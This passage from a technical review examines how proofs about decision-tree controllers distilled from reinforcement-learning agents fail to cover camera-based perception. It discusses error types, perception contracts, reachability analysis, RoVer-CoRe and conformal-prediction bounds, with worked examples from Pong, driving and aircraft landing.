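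Such mistakes did occur in the Skiing examples given to the language model. In some images, it labelled the skier as a decoration, and in others it labelled a stray region as the skier. The researchers report that the resulting code still worked well across frames, but don't compare its output with the true positions.

### Types of perception error

Named objects have the advantage that someone can check them. A person can look at the screen and see that the reported ball position is wrong, whereas F13 has no true value to compare it with. The errors fall into five types:

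- The module can miss an object, like the undetected car in the driving example. The consequences are milder in BabyAI, where iTRACE's tree receives the position (0, −5) when there is no ball in view, and turns left to search. If the module has only failed to detect the ball, the tree wastes a few steps.
- It can invent an object, as when a stray region becomes the skier. A car might then brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.
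- It can swap two objects. Each input of a tree belongs to a particular object, so if two enemies at heights 40 and 100 trade places in the list, both appear to have moved 60 pixels in one step.
- It can displace an object, as in the coordinate errors that Luo and colleagues measured.
- It can report an object late. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a policy that used SPACE needed 50 milliseconds per decision in Pong. An emulator can wait for the answer, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time.

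The noise test by Delfosse and colleagues covered only missed and displaced objects. They suggest that a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, could make the agents more robust. Such a filter works well against random errors that average out over time, but much less well against persistent ones.

All these errors also matter for a proof about the tree, which normally takes the list as correct.

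### When perception is right but the tree uses the wrong object

Accurate perception doesn't ensure that a policy uses the right information. When Delfosse and colleagues inspected the unguided SCoBot for Pong, they found that it largely ignored the ball. In the example they show, the tree chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

The INTERPRETER program uses the same shortcut, which works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. The ball also flickers on screen, which Delfosse and colleagues think may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

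They then tested the agents in a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. The scores of both the unguided SCoBots and the neural networks that play from pixels dropped to the level of a random policy, so using object lists or trees didn't cause the shortcut. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not exposed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but they don't show how the network uses each object.

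A perception module could arguably fail in that version because one of the expected objects is missing. That doesn't explain why the INTERPRETER program got worse in the variant where the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. All the coordinates can be exactly right in that variant, but the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's height.

Luo and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in a system with a learned perception module and a policy made of equations. In one Pong state they analysed, the choice of action was more sensitive to the position of the opponent's paddle than to the ball's. So other policies can learn this shortcut too, probably because nothing in the training games favours relying on the ball instead.

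Because the objects were named, Delfosse and colleagues could repair the agent simply by removing the opponent from the object list and retraining. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They couldn't have done this with 16 unnamed features, because any of the features might contain information about the opponent.

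A safety proof would expose the shortcut only if its model of the game allowed the opponent to move independently of the ball. If the model assumed that the opponent always follows the ball, the proof could succeed for a policy that fails when the opponent behaves differently.

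## What a proof about the tree covers and what it leaves out

A closed-loop proof about a distilled tree usually describes a simpler system than the one that will run. The proof assumes the tree receives the true state, but a machine with a camera has to estimate it.

### The verified loop and the deployed loop

Let $x$ be the true symbolic state, $x'$ the state one step later, $f$ the dynamics and $T$ the tree. The verifier analyses the loop

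$$x' = f(x, T(x)).$$

A machine with a camera runs a longer loop:

$$x' = f\big(x,\, T(g(c(x, w)))\big).$$

The camera $c$ produces an image from the true state and the nuisance conditions $w$, which are everything else that affects the image, such as lighting, rain or dirt on the lens. The perception module $g$ turns the image into an estimated state, and the tree picks an action from that estimate. The physics still acts on the true state, so the first argument of $f$ is the same in both loops.

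The two loops behave identically as long as the tree picks the same action in both, which means $T(g(c(x,w))) = T(x)$ at every step. Perception doesn't have to be exact for this. If the tree tests whether the ball is left of the paddle, an error of a few pixels doesn't change the result when the ball is far to the left. But a small error can change the action when a value is close to a threshold. The first equation contains neither $c$ nor $g$, so a proof about it can't rule this out.

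*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a loop much like the second one and treats the step from state to image as unknown. It splits this step into a known model of the ideal image, which can come from a simulator, and unknown noise, such as blur, which must be learned from recorded data.

Even the most recent work on verifying trees uses the shorter loop. König and colleagues' method, VESPA, needs exact states and known, deterministic dynamics. When a proof fails, VESPA traces the failure back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps in 53 of 60 runs. This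 is progress, but the tree still receives the car's exact position and speed.

### A proof that a tree never loses toy Pong

The toy Pong proof by Bastani and colleagues is short enough to follow in full. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle extends 4 units to either side of its centre. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen, bounces without losing speed, and has a vertical speed between 1 and 2 units per step.

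A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so Bastani and colleagues proved a claim about a limited number of steps. Whenever the ball is in the upper half, it will be there again within

$$t_{\max} = \lceil 2 \times 20 / 1 \rceil = 40$$

steps. If the paddle misses, the game ends and the ball never returns. If the ball always returns, the same claim applies again from its new position, and so on forever. A property that carries over in this way is called an inductive invariant.

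Let $\psi_t$ mean that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$. Let $\phi_t$ mean that the state at step $t$ follows from the previous state under the dynamics and the tree. The claim is then

$$\psi_0 \wedge \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40} \;\Rightarrow\; \psi_1 \vee \dots \vee \psi_{40}.$$

Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this claim to the SMT solver Z3. Any solution Z3 finds is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the tree never loses.

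The neural teacher lasted the maximum of 250 steps in test games, and the 31-node tree extracted from it also played perfectly. But Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts close to one side and can get past the paddle, which keeps moving back and forth.

Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample by hand and found two ways to repair the system. They could add a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly, or make the paddle one unit longer, half a unit on each side. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each verification took less than 5 seconds.

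The neural teacher didn't lose from the counterexample's starting state, so distillation introduced this flaw. But Bastani and colleagues point out that they can't know whether the teacher loses from some other state. The tree's advantage is that a solver could find its flaw and then confirm the repair.

### Which steps fail when positions are estimated

Suppose a camera films toy Pong and a perception module estimates the five numbers. Much of the proof still holds because it relies on facts about the real ball, which starts in the upper half, bounces without losing speed and ends the game if it gets past the paddle.

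The constraints $\phi_1$ to $\phi_{40}$ no longer describe the machine, because they apply the tree's tests to the true state, while the tree's action now depends on the estimate. The same position and speed can lead to different actions in different lighting, so the true state no longer determines the next state. Z3's result is still correct for the original constraints, but it no longer applies to the machine.

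Suppose a tree compares the ball's horizontal position, which ranges from 0 to 30, with ten thresholds, and the estimated position can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. The estimate may fall on the wrong side of a threshold when the ball is within 0.5 of it. The ten resulting bands, each one unit wide, cover up to 10 of the 30 units, so the error may change the tree's action in up to a third of the range. The share is smaller if the bands overlap or if the tree picks the same action on both sides of a threshold.

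If the positions and errors are both spread evenly, the estimate crosses the threshold in a quarter of the cases inside a band, so the tree is wrong in about 8% of all decisions rather than a third. A safety proof can't rely on that average, because it has to cover every possible game, including one in which every error points in the harmful direction.

Half a unit can matter in this game. Lengthening the paddle by half a unit on each side repaired the original tree, so that tree must have missed the ball by less than that. The repaired versions may have more room for error, but Bastani and colleagues didn't test them with estimated positions.

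With the same position error, a speed calculated from two successive positions can be off by 1 unit per step, so a ball falling 1 unit per step could appear still. A one-step delay adds another error, because the ball may have moved as much as 2 units horizontally and 2 vertically in that time.

### The gaps between the two loops

A proof about the short loop leaves at least five gaps:

- The perception module can give a wrong output on an ordinary image. It may misplace the ball even though the lighting is normal and the training data contained many similar images.
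- It can meet unfamiliar images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) warns that a change of environment can violate the assumptions about perception on which a system's proof rests. The proof remains valid on paper, but its conditions no longer hold.
- The state may have no entry for an object. If a second ball appeared in toy Pong, the five numbers would have no place for it, however good the perception module was. A car's controller has the same problem with a mattress on the road if its state lists only vehicles and pedestrians.
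- The tree may act on an old image and on estimated speeds, while the proof gives it the current state and exact speeds.
- The dynamics may be wrong. The cart-pole safety proof by Bastani and colleagues replaces the pole's true equations with a linear approximation, which is good only near the upright position, and covers just ten steps.

Most of these gaps also affect neural controllers. A network that maps images directly to actions can misread an ordinary image, fail on an unfamiliar one or react too late. An incorrect model of the dynamics undermines a proof about any controller. Verifying the tree leaves these problems in place, though they don't come from replacing the network with a perception module and a tree.

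The missing entry is different because the tree can't respond to the mattress unless the perception module reports it as something on the list. A network that receives the whole image has the pixels that show the mattress and may brake, although nothing guarantees that it will.

Neural controllers also often violate safety properties when researchers check them directly. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and reports that the best available neural agents violated most of them. The method needs only the emulator, which can take the place of $f$ and $c$ because it computes both the next state and the next frame. No equivalent exists for a real street, where weather and dirty lenses also affect the image.

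Researchers are trying to narrow the gaps on the perception side. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds statistical bounds on the perception error to the proof. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models how states produce images.

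### What VIPER's robustness check measures

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues could check only robustness, not safety. A tree is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if it picks the same action in every state within $\varepsilon$ of $s_0$ in each coordinate.

The largest such $\varepsilon$ is easy to compute for a tree. For every leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the distance to the nearest state that leads to that leaf. The smallest of these distances is the robustness radius.

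Bastani and colleagues computed the radius at five random states and got values from 0.5 to 2.8. Each computation took less than 2.9 seconds. They also trained a neural policy on the same symbolic inputs and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks. Four of these checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth hadn't finished after an hour.

These results show that trees are much faster to check, but the radii are little evidence of safety with a camera. Each radius applies to a single state, and a sixth state could have a much smaller one. Every tree that uses more than one action has states with radii close to zero, next to a threshold where the action changes.

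The radius also measures changes in symbolic coordinates, not in pixels. Depending on the perception module, a slightly darker image might leave the estimated ball position unchanged or move it across the screen. The check doesn't include that module, so to use a radius of 0.5, someone would have to show separately that the module's error stays below 0.5 in that state.

Such accuracy isn't easy to get. INSIGHT, which trains perception and policy together, had an average position error of nearly 3 pixels in Pong. If VIPER's coordinates are also in pixels, that error is more than five times the smallest radius.

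A single radius also covers quantities with different units, since VIPER's list of features contains positions, speeds, an acceleration and a jerk. Even a large radius shows only that the action stays the same, and that action could still be wrong.

### Does verification need symbolic states anyway?

Bastani and colleagues argue that symbolic inputs are acceptable partly because verification usually needs a model of the dynamics over symbolic states anyway. They add that such models are available for most real robots, including sophisticated ones such as the walking robot ATLAS.

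This defence is partly right. Collisions and falls are physical events, so a proof has to describe them with physical quantities, even if the controller is a network that takes in images. Verifying the tree over symbolic states is also useful, because a tree that fails with perfect information isn't a safe basis for a system with imperfect information. The counterexample in toy Pong shows the kind of fault worth finding before anyone adds a camera.

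But the defence justifies only one of the two uses of $x$ in the verified loop. The dynamics $f$ act on the true state in the deployed loop too. Giving the true state to the tree as well is an additional assumption, which a model of the dynamics doesn't justify.

The assumption is more reasonable for some sensors than for others. An encoder on a motor shaft measures an angle directly, and the manufacturer usually specifies its error range. A controller that uses only such readings may come close to the ideal loop. A camera-based estimate of the distance to a pedestrian has no comparable specification.

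Engineers often design the estimator and the controller separately. For linear systems, under standard assumptions about noise and cost, the separation principle shows that combining the two designs gives the best overall controller. A tree switches abruptly between actions, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) points out that most methods with guarantees either work only for low-dimensional linear systems or rely on this separation. It adds that the separation rules out actions taken to gather information. For example, if a parked van hides a crossing, a careful driver slows down to get a better view. A tree over exact states has no input for whether the crossing is visible, so it can't learn to slow down for that reason.

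### Object detection with a verified safety check

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition on perception openly. Their method, VSRL, doesn't distill the policy. A neural policy still acts on the full image, but a safety check can overrule it:

1. An object detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety.
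2. The neural policy proposes an action.
3. A formula checks whether the action is safe for those positions.
4. If it isn't, VSRL replaces it with a random safe action.

Hunt and colleagues derive the formula from a model whose safety they proved with a theorem prover. In their simplest example, a vehicle has to avoid a fixed obstacle. It moves at speed $v$, can brake at rate $B$ and chooses a new acceleration $a$ at most $T$ seconds after the last one (here $T$ is a time, not the tree). If $d$ is the estimated distance to the obstacle and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for perception error, their condition amounts to

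$$d - \varepsilon > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle travels if it accelerates for $T$ seconds and then brakes to a stop. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second that holds its speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 11 metres. With an allowance of half a metre, the action is safe only if the estimated distance is more than 11.5 metres.

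Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL in four simple two-dimensional environments and compared it with PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. The table shows the median number of unsafe actions during training and the final reward.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
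| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up around obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL avoided every unsafe action with little or no loss of reward, but the images were very easy to interpret. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background, and the environments used the same simple graphics. In the three environments that simulate continuous motion, separate sensors supplied speed and heading, so the detector didn't have to estimate them. The experiments therefore hardly tested how VSRL handles unfamiliar images or estimated speeds.

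The formal guarantee assumes that the detector places every relevant object within $\varepsilon$ of its true position, that a safe action is always available, and that the models of the dynamics and of the agent's behaviour are both correct where safety is concerned. The proof shows that the extracted positions remain safe. Only the assumption about the detector connects those positions to the real objects, and a single missed object violates it.

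In the preprint of the same title, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) called all four assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems. The published version calls the assumption about the detector strong, because no method existed for verifying that a detector's errors stay within $\varepsilon$ and there was no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail.

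Verification of detectors has improved since then, but only on a small scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a cut-down version of the detector YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The task is to prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after any bounded change to a given image. Such a proof doesn't cover other images or detections of objects that aren't there.

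*LipSSD* (2026) reviews further work of this kind, including a verified runway detector for crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and concludes that such methods don't yet work for large detectors and datasets. It also reports that a deliberate attack on runway images cut a standard, unverified detector's mean average precision, a common accuracy score out of 100, from 96.5 to 2.2. A more robust design fell from 88.8 to 37.4. These drops came from deliberate attacks rather than ordinary weather, but they show that high accuracy on test images doesn't establish a bound on the error.

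VSRL has an advantage over a tree that depends entirely on symbolic inputs, because it needs a detector only for objects that affect safety, while the neural policy can use everything else in the image. In the first environment, for example, the detector finds the agent and the O's but not the X's that earn the reward. Hunt and colleagues argue that handcrafted features "often miss important signals hidden in the raw data". Although the policy can use those signals to earn more reward, the safety check can't use them to prevent a collision.

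### A verified drone team without cameras

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* distills the policies of a team of drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 by 20 grid for three targets. Each drone receives 14 numbers and has no camera. The numbers include its position, its velocity and the number of drones nearby.

Trees fitted to these numbers alone matched the neural policy in only 78.2% of cases. So the researchers designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbouring drones, which raised fidelity to 97.9%. The resulting trees have about 1,800 tests each.

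They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a system with a finite number of states. Every feature that a tree tests has to be computable from the model's exact variables. This makes the analysis precise, but it also means the model can't represent errors in a drone's estimate of its neighbours' positions.

For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two requirements they failed were about finding all three targets in time and dividing up the work.

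The result assumes exact sensing and relies on several other approximations. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers analyse the drones in pairs and estimate the behaviour of the others from 1,000 recorded episodes. They acknowledge that the resulting bounds aren't provably conservative. They also say that errors in these estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability for seven drones and that the total would still be well below 1%, which can't be right because 1.68 points alone is more than 1%.

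Applying the result to the original neural policy is another step. If $\hat{p}$ is the tree's collision probability, $H$ the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the share of states in which the tree and the network disagree, the paper's bound on the network's collision probability is

$$p \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2.$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, as the researchers acknowledge. They rely instead on 10,000 simulated episodes, in which the network's collision rate was 0.2%. This result is good evidence about the network in this simulator, but it is not a proof.

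At each leaf, the PRISM model replaces the tree's action with a random one in about 6% of cases on average, to reflect how often the neural policy disagrees with that leaf. Removing these random actions lowers the collision probability only from 0.3% to 0.25%, so occasional wrong actions seem to add few collisions. Camera errors could be more dangerous because they needn't be random. If glare hid a neighbouring drone for several seconds, the tree would make the same mistake at every step while the two drones approached each other.

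## Adding a bound on perception error to the proof

A proof about a decision tree can cover a machine with a camera if it doesn't assume that the tree receives the true state. Such proofs usually assume a perception contract instead, which is a bound on how far the state estimated from camera images can be from the true state. The verifier then has to show that the tree keeps the system safe for every estimate within that bound.

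### Conformance and correctness

For each true state $x$ in some region $X$, a perception contract specifies a set $E(x)$ of possible estimates. For the camera $c$, conditions $w$ and perception module $g$ of the deployed loop, the contract requires that

$$g(c(x,w)) \in E(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } w \in W,$$

where $W$ is the range of conditions it covers, such as daylight without rain. In the simplest case, $E(x)$ contains every estimate within a fixed distance of $x$. It can also vary with the state, since a camera usually judges the distance to a nearby car better than the distance to a remote one.

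Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two conditions. Conformance means that the perception module's output really does lie in $E(x)$. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever estimate in $E(x)$ the controller receives. For a tree $T$, the verifier therefore works with a set of possible next states instead of a single one:

$$x' \in \{\, f(x, T(z)) : z \in E(x) \,\}.$$

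A computer can prove correctness from the dynamics and the tree, without images. Conformance depends on the camera and the neural network, so it is as hard to prove as any other claim about perception. Engineers can at least test it separately.

A larger $E(x)$ makes conformance easier to achieve and safety harder. If $E(x)$ contains every conceivable estimate, conformance is trivial, but hardly any controller is safe. No real camera conforms if $E(x)$ contains only the true state, which is the case the original proof covers.

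### Reachability when the tree receives estimates

The verifier can follow a tree under a perception contract as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains all the possible true states.
2. Collect all the estimates that the contract allows for states in the box.
3. Find every leaf of the tree that at least one of these estimates reaches.
4. For each of these leaves, take the part of the box that can produce such an estimate, apply the leaf's action and compute the next states.
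5. Check whether any of the next states is unsafe. If none is, repeat from step 2 with each new box until the horizon.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its tree has a single test. If the estimated distance is at most 12 metres, the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and otherwise it keeps its speed. The car's speed measurement is exact, but the distance estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres.

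If the true distance is between 12.2 and 12.4 metres, a tree with exact inputs keeps its speed. With the error, the estimate can be anywhere from 11.7 to 12.9 metres, which touches both leaves, so the verifier has to continue with two boxes:

- If the car keeps its speed, the distance falls to between 11.2 and 11.4 metres.
- If it brakes, the distance falls to between 11.225 and 11.425 metres, and the speed drops to 9.5 metres per second.

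At the next step, every possible estimate is below 12 metres, so the car brakes in both cases and no further branching occurs.

We can also calculate how much error this tree tolerates. If the error is at most $e$, the car is certain to brake once the true distance is $12 - e$ metres or less. The car travels up to 1 metre between decisions, so it may not start braking until it is slightly more than $11 - e$ metres from the obstacle. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the tree is safe for errors of up to 1 metre. A larger error can cause a collision.

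Branching is brief here because the car passes the threshold quickly. If it stayed near the threshold for 20 steps, two possible actions at each step would allow about a million sequences. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* describes limiting this growth by merging branches whose reachable sets overlap. Merging gives the verifier fewer boxes to process, but the merged boxes are larger and may include states the system can't reach, so false alarms become more likely.

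### Why speeds suffer most

As in the toy Pong example, position errors can add up when a perception module calculates speed from two successive estimates. If each estimate can be off by $e$ in either direction and the time between them is $\Delta t$, the speed can be off by as much as

$$\frac{2e}{\Delta t}.$$

On cart-pole, where the usual time step is 0.02 seconds, an angle error of half a degree allows an error of up to 50 degrees per second in the angular velocity. A faster camera makes this bound worse, because $\Delta t$ is in the denominator.

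Comparing positions further apart in time helps only up to a point. Over a window of length $\tau$, position errors contribute only $2e/\tau$ to the speed error. But the comparison gives the average speed over the window, which can differ from the current speed by up to $a\tau/2$ if the object can accelerate or brake at up to $a$. The total error is smallest when $\tau = 2\sqrt{e/a}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ea}$. For a car ahead that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a position error of half a metre, the best window is about 0.63 seconds, and the speed can still be wrong by about 3.2 metres per second, or 11 kilometres per hour.

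The box of possible states can therefore overlap many more leaves in a tree that tests speeds than in one that tests only positions. A plain box also exaggerates the uncertainty, because it treats the errors in position and speed as independent when both come from the same position estimates. The verifier can avoid this exaggeration by storing the previous estimate as part of the state, but that adds variables and slows the computation.

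### RoVer-CoRe: treating perception error as an opponent

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify controllers with a method called RoVer-CoRe. It models the state estimate as the true state plus an error, $\hat{x} = x + e$, and assumes only that each component of $e$ stays within a bound. It then verifies the controller against the most harmful allowed error at every moment.

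RoVer-CoRe divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the end of the time horizon. For each grid state, it computes how close to failure the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the system. The states from which these errors can cause a failure form the unsafe region, and the system is safe if it starts anywhere else.

The hardest step is finding the worst error for a complicated controller. Lin and colleagues can find it exactly if the controller is simple or they can enumerate its outputs. This should work for a decision tree, because the verifier can list the leaves that the possible estimates reach and pick the most harmful action, but Lin and colleagues didn't test one. For a neural network, they first compute upper and lower limits on its output, which makes the result more conservative.

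#### An aircraft on a runway

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images from a wing camera, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then chose bounds that contained a given share of those errors.

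Lin and colleagues could prove that an aircraft starting from the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds, as long as the bounds contained no more than 99.68% of the observed errors. The original controller was no longer safe at 99.7%, but they tried other settings for the steering formula and found controllers that were.

A 20-second run at ten images per second has 200 images. With 99.68% coverage, an average of 0.64 of them would have an error outside the bounds. The proof doesn't cover a run with such an error, but the run won't necessarily fail, because the proof assumes the worst error within the bounds at every moment.

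#### A rover in the dark

The second case study is a simulated rover that must avoid obstacles during the lunar night. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and turning them on resets the error to zero. Lin and colleagues compared a controller stored as a table with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network's unsafe region was consistently larger, partly because it imitated the table imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output were loose.

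Lin and colleagues also tested the table-based controller with 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state. These tests missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. They then used RoVer-CoRe to decide when the rover has to turn its headlights on, and the rover stayed safe when it started from positions that had previously led to collisions.

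#### Comparison with a set-based tool

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, which tracks reachable states as geometric shapes. Both verified the same neural controller on a simplified rover task with one obstacle. The allowed errors were 0.5 metres in each direction and 0.1 radians in heading. The table shows the volume of the unsafe region that each tool computed, in square metres times radians.

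| Time horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

NNV's regions are larger because it encloses the reachable states in a new box at every step, and the excess from each box carries over to the next. The box-based method that König and colleagues use for trees probably has a similar problem. Without the boxes, the ratio at 1 second fell to 2.0, but NNV couldn't go much beyond that horizon because the number of shapes grew exponentially.

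A drawback of the grid is that its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. These systems have only three, so about 100 points per variable gives a million grid states, but six variables at the same resolution would give a trillion. Lin and colleagues name better scalability as a goal for future work.

### Contracts learned from images

RoVer-CoRe uses one error bound for the whole state space, but perception modules are usually more accurate in some situations than in others. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed contracts that take this into account.

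#### Lane keeping

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated electric vehicle that detects lanes with a neural network called LaneNet. LaneNet's output gives the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and a standard controller uses these to compute the steering.

Hsieh and colleagues divided the possible positions and angles into as many as 160 cells and built a contract for each cell:

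1. They compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values in at least 300 images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the typical estimate. This accounts for systematic errors, such as always placing the car slightly too far left.
2. They computed the smallest deviation from this typical estimate that would make the controller violate the safety requirement.
3. They set the contract's limit just below that deviation.

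The contract therefore allows as much perception error as is safe. Hsieh and colleagues combined it with the code for the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, and used a program verifier to prove that the requirement holds. The proof doesn't establish whether LaneNet conforms to the contract, which they could only estimate from further sample images.

In several cells, over 90% of LaneNet's estimates satisfied the contract. In others, almost none did, especially where the car was near the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead. This is because the requirement is that the car's combined position and heading error never increase, and when that error is already close to zero, almost any inaccurate estimate increases it.

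Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters less because the car is in a good position there. That's reasonable in practice, but a car that drives well spends most of its time in those cells, so a complete proof would need a requirement that tolerates small deviations. Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern with a farm robot that drives between crop rows.

#### Landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues applied contracts to an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay within a series of shrinking boxes as it descends.

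The algorithm learns a contract from sample images and computes the reachable states. If some reachable states lie outside the boxes, it divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which perception is least accurate, and learns a new contract. It stops when it finds either a proof or a set of starting states and conditions that leads to a violation.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting conditions in which it could prove that any system satisfying the contract lands safely. The range excluded some surprising conditions, such as nearly normal daylight with the sun at certain angles. Glare then made the runway too bright for the network to find the points, although the same sun angles helped in darker conditions.

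The sample estimates satisfied the contract 92.4% of the time, above the researchers' target of 90%. They needed about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the true rate was within one percentage point of the measured rate. The required number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 percentage points would need about 345 million samples.

Li and colleagues also simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions. All 30 stayed within the boxes, but one left the proof's reachable set. This was possible because 1.4% of the estimates, about 14 per landing, violated the contract. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a typical landing, and the evidence that the actual aircraft lands safely comes mainly from the simulations. In the excluded conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed.

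Li and colleagues found similar results for a racing drone, although they lowered the target to 70% because the drone's perception was so sensitive to the conditions. The final contract covered 72.4% of the sample estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the permitted conditions were safe, compared with one of 20 in other conditions.

None of these contracts covers a speed estimated from images. The lane-keeping car drives at a constant speed, the landing system estimates everything except the aircraft's velocity, and the drone's camera supplies only its position and one angle. Speed is the quantity with the largest errors, and a tree for driving in traffic would need it.

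### Getting a bound from a limited number of runs

For some objects, engineers can derive an error bound from geometry instead of data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for a camera that looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. The bound holds only if the whole object is in view and the image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Pedestrians and most other things on a road have no such geometric description.

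The usual alternative is conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It works as follows:

1. Run the system $N$ times with extra sensors that measure the true state.
2. Give each run a score, such as its largest perception error.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and use the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound.

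The next run's score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks among all the scores, so it stays within the bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If a verifier proves the tree is safe for all errors within the bound, the next run is also safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

#### The cost of covering 200 steps

Suppose we want a 95% guarantee for a run of 200 steps. One approach is to compute a separate bound for each step and add up the failure probabilities. The total may be at most 5%, so each step may fail with a probability of only $0.05/200 = 0.00025$, which means a confidence of 99.975% per step. The position in the sorted list can't be larger than $N$, so

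$$(N+1) \times 0.00025 \ge 1,$$

which requires at least 3,999 samples for each step. Steps from the same run aren't independent, so this means 3,999 separate runs.

Scoring each run by its largest error avoids this problem. Each run then has one score, and there is one event with a failure probability of 5%, so we need $(N+1) \times 0.05 \ge 1$, which 19 runs satisfy.

With 19 runs, though, the bound is just the largest error observed, so it depends heavily on which runs were sampled. The 95% is an average over all the samples we might have drawn. In about one sample in seven, the largest of 19 errors would cover fewer than 90% of future runs. A 95% guarantee is also far too weak for a car. For a failure probability of one in a million, even the method that requires fewer runs needs 999,999.

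A single bound for the whole run can be unnecessarily wide, because the step with the largest error sets the bound for every step. Researchers have therefore tried giving each time step its own weight. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead divides the state space into regions and computes a bound for each, because errors often depend more on the system's state than on how much time has passed. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, regardless of when in the run the system reaches that speed.

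*Statistical-Symbolic Verification* extends this idea to regions defined by several variables. It chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. It tests the method on Mountain Car with image input and on a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that vary over time.

### When the calibration data no longer apply

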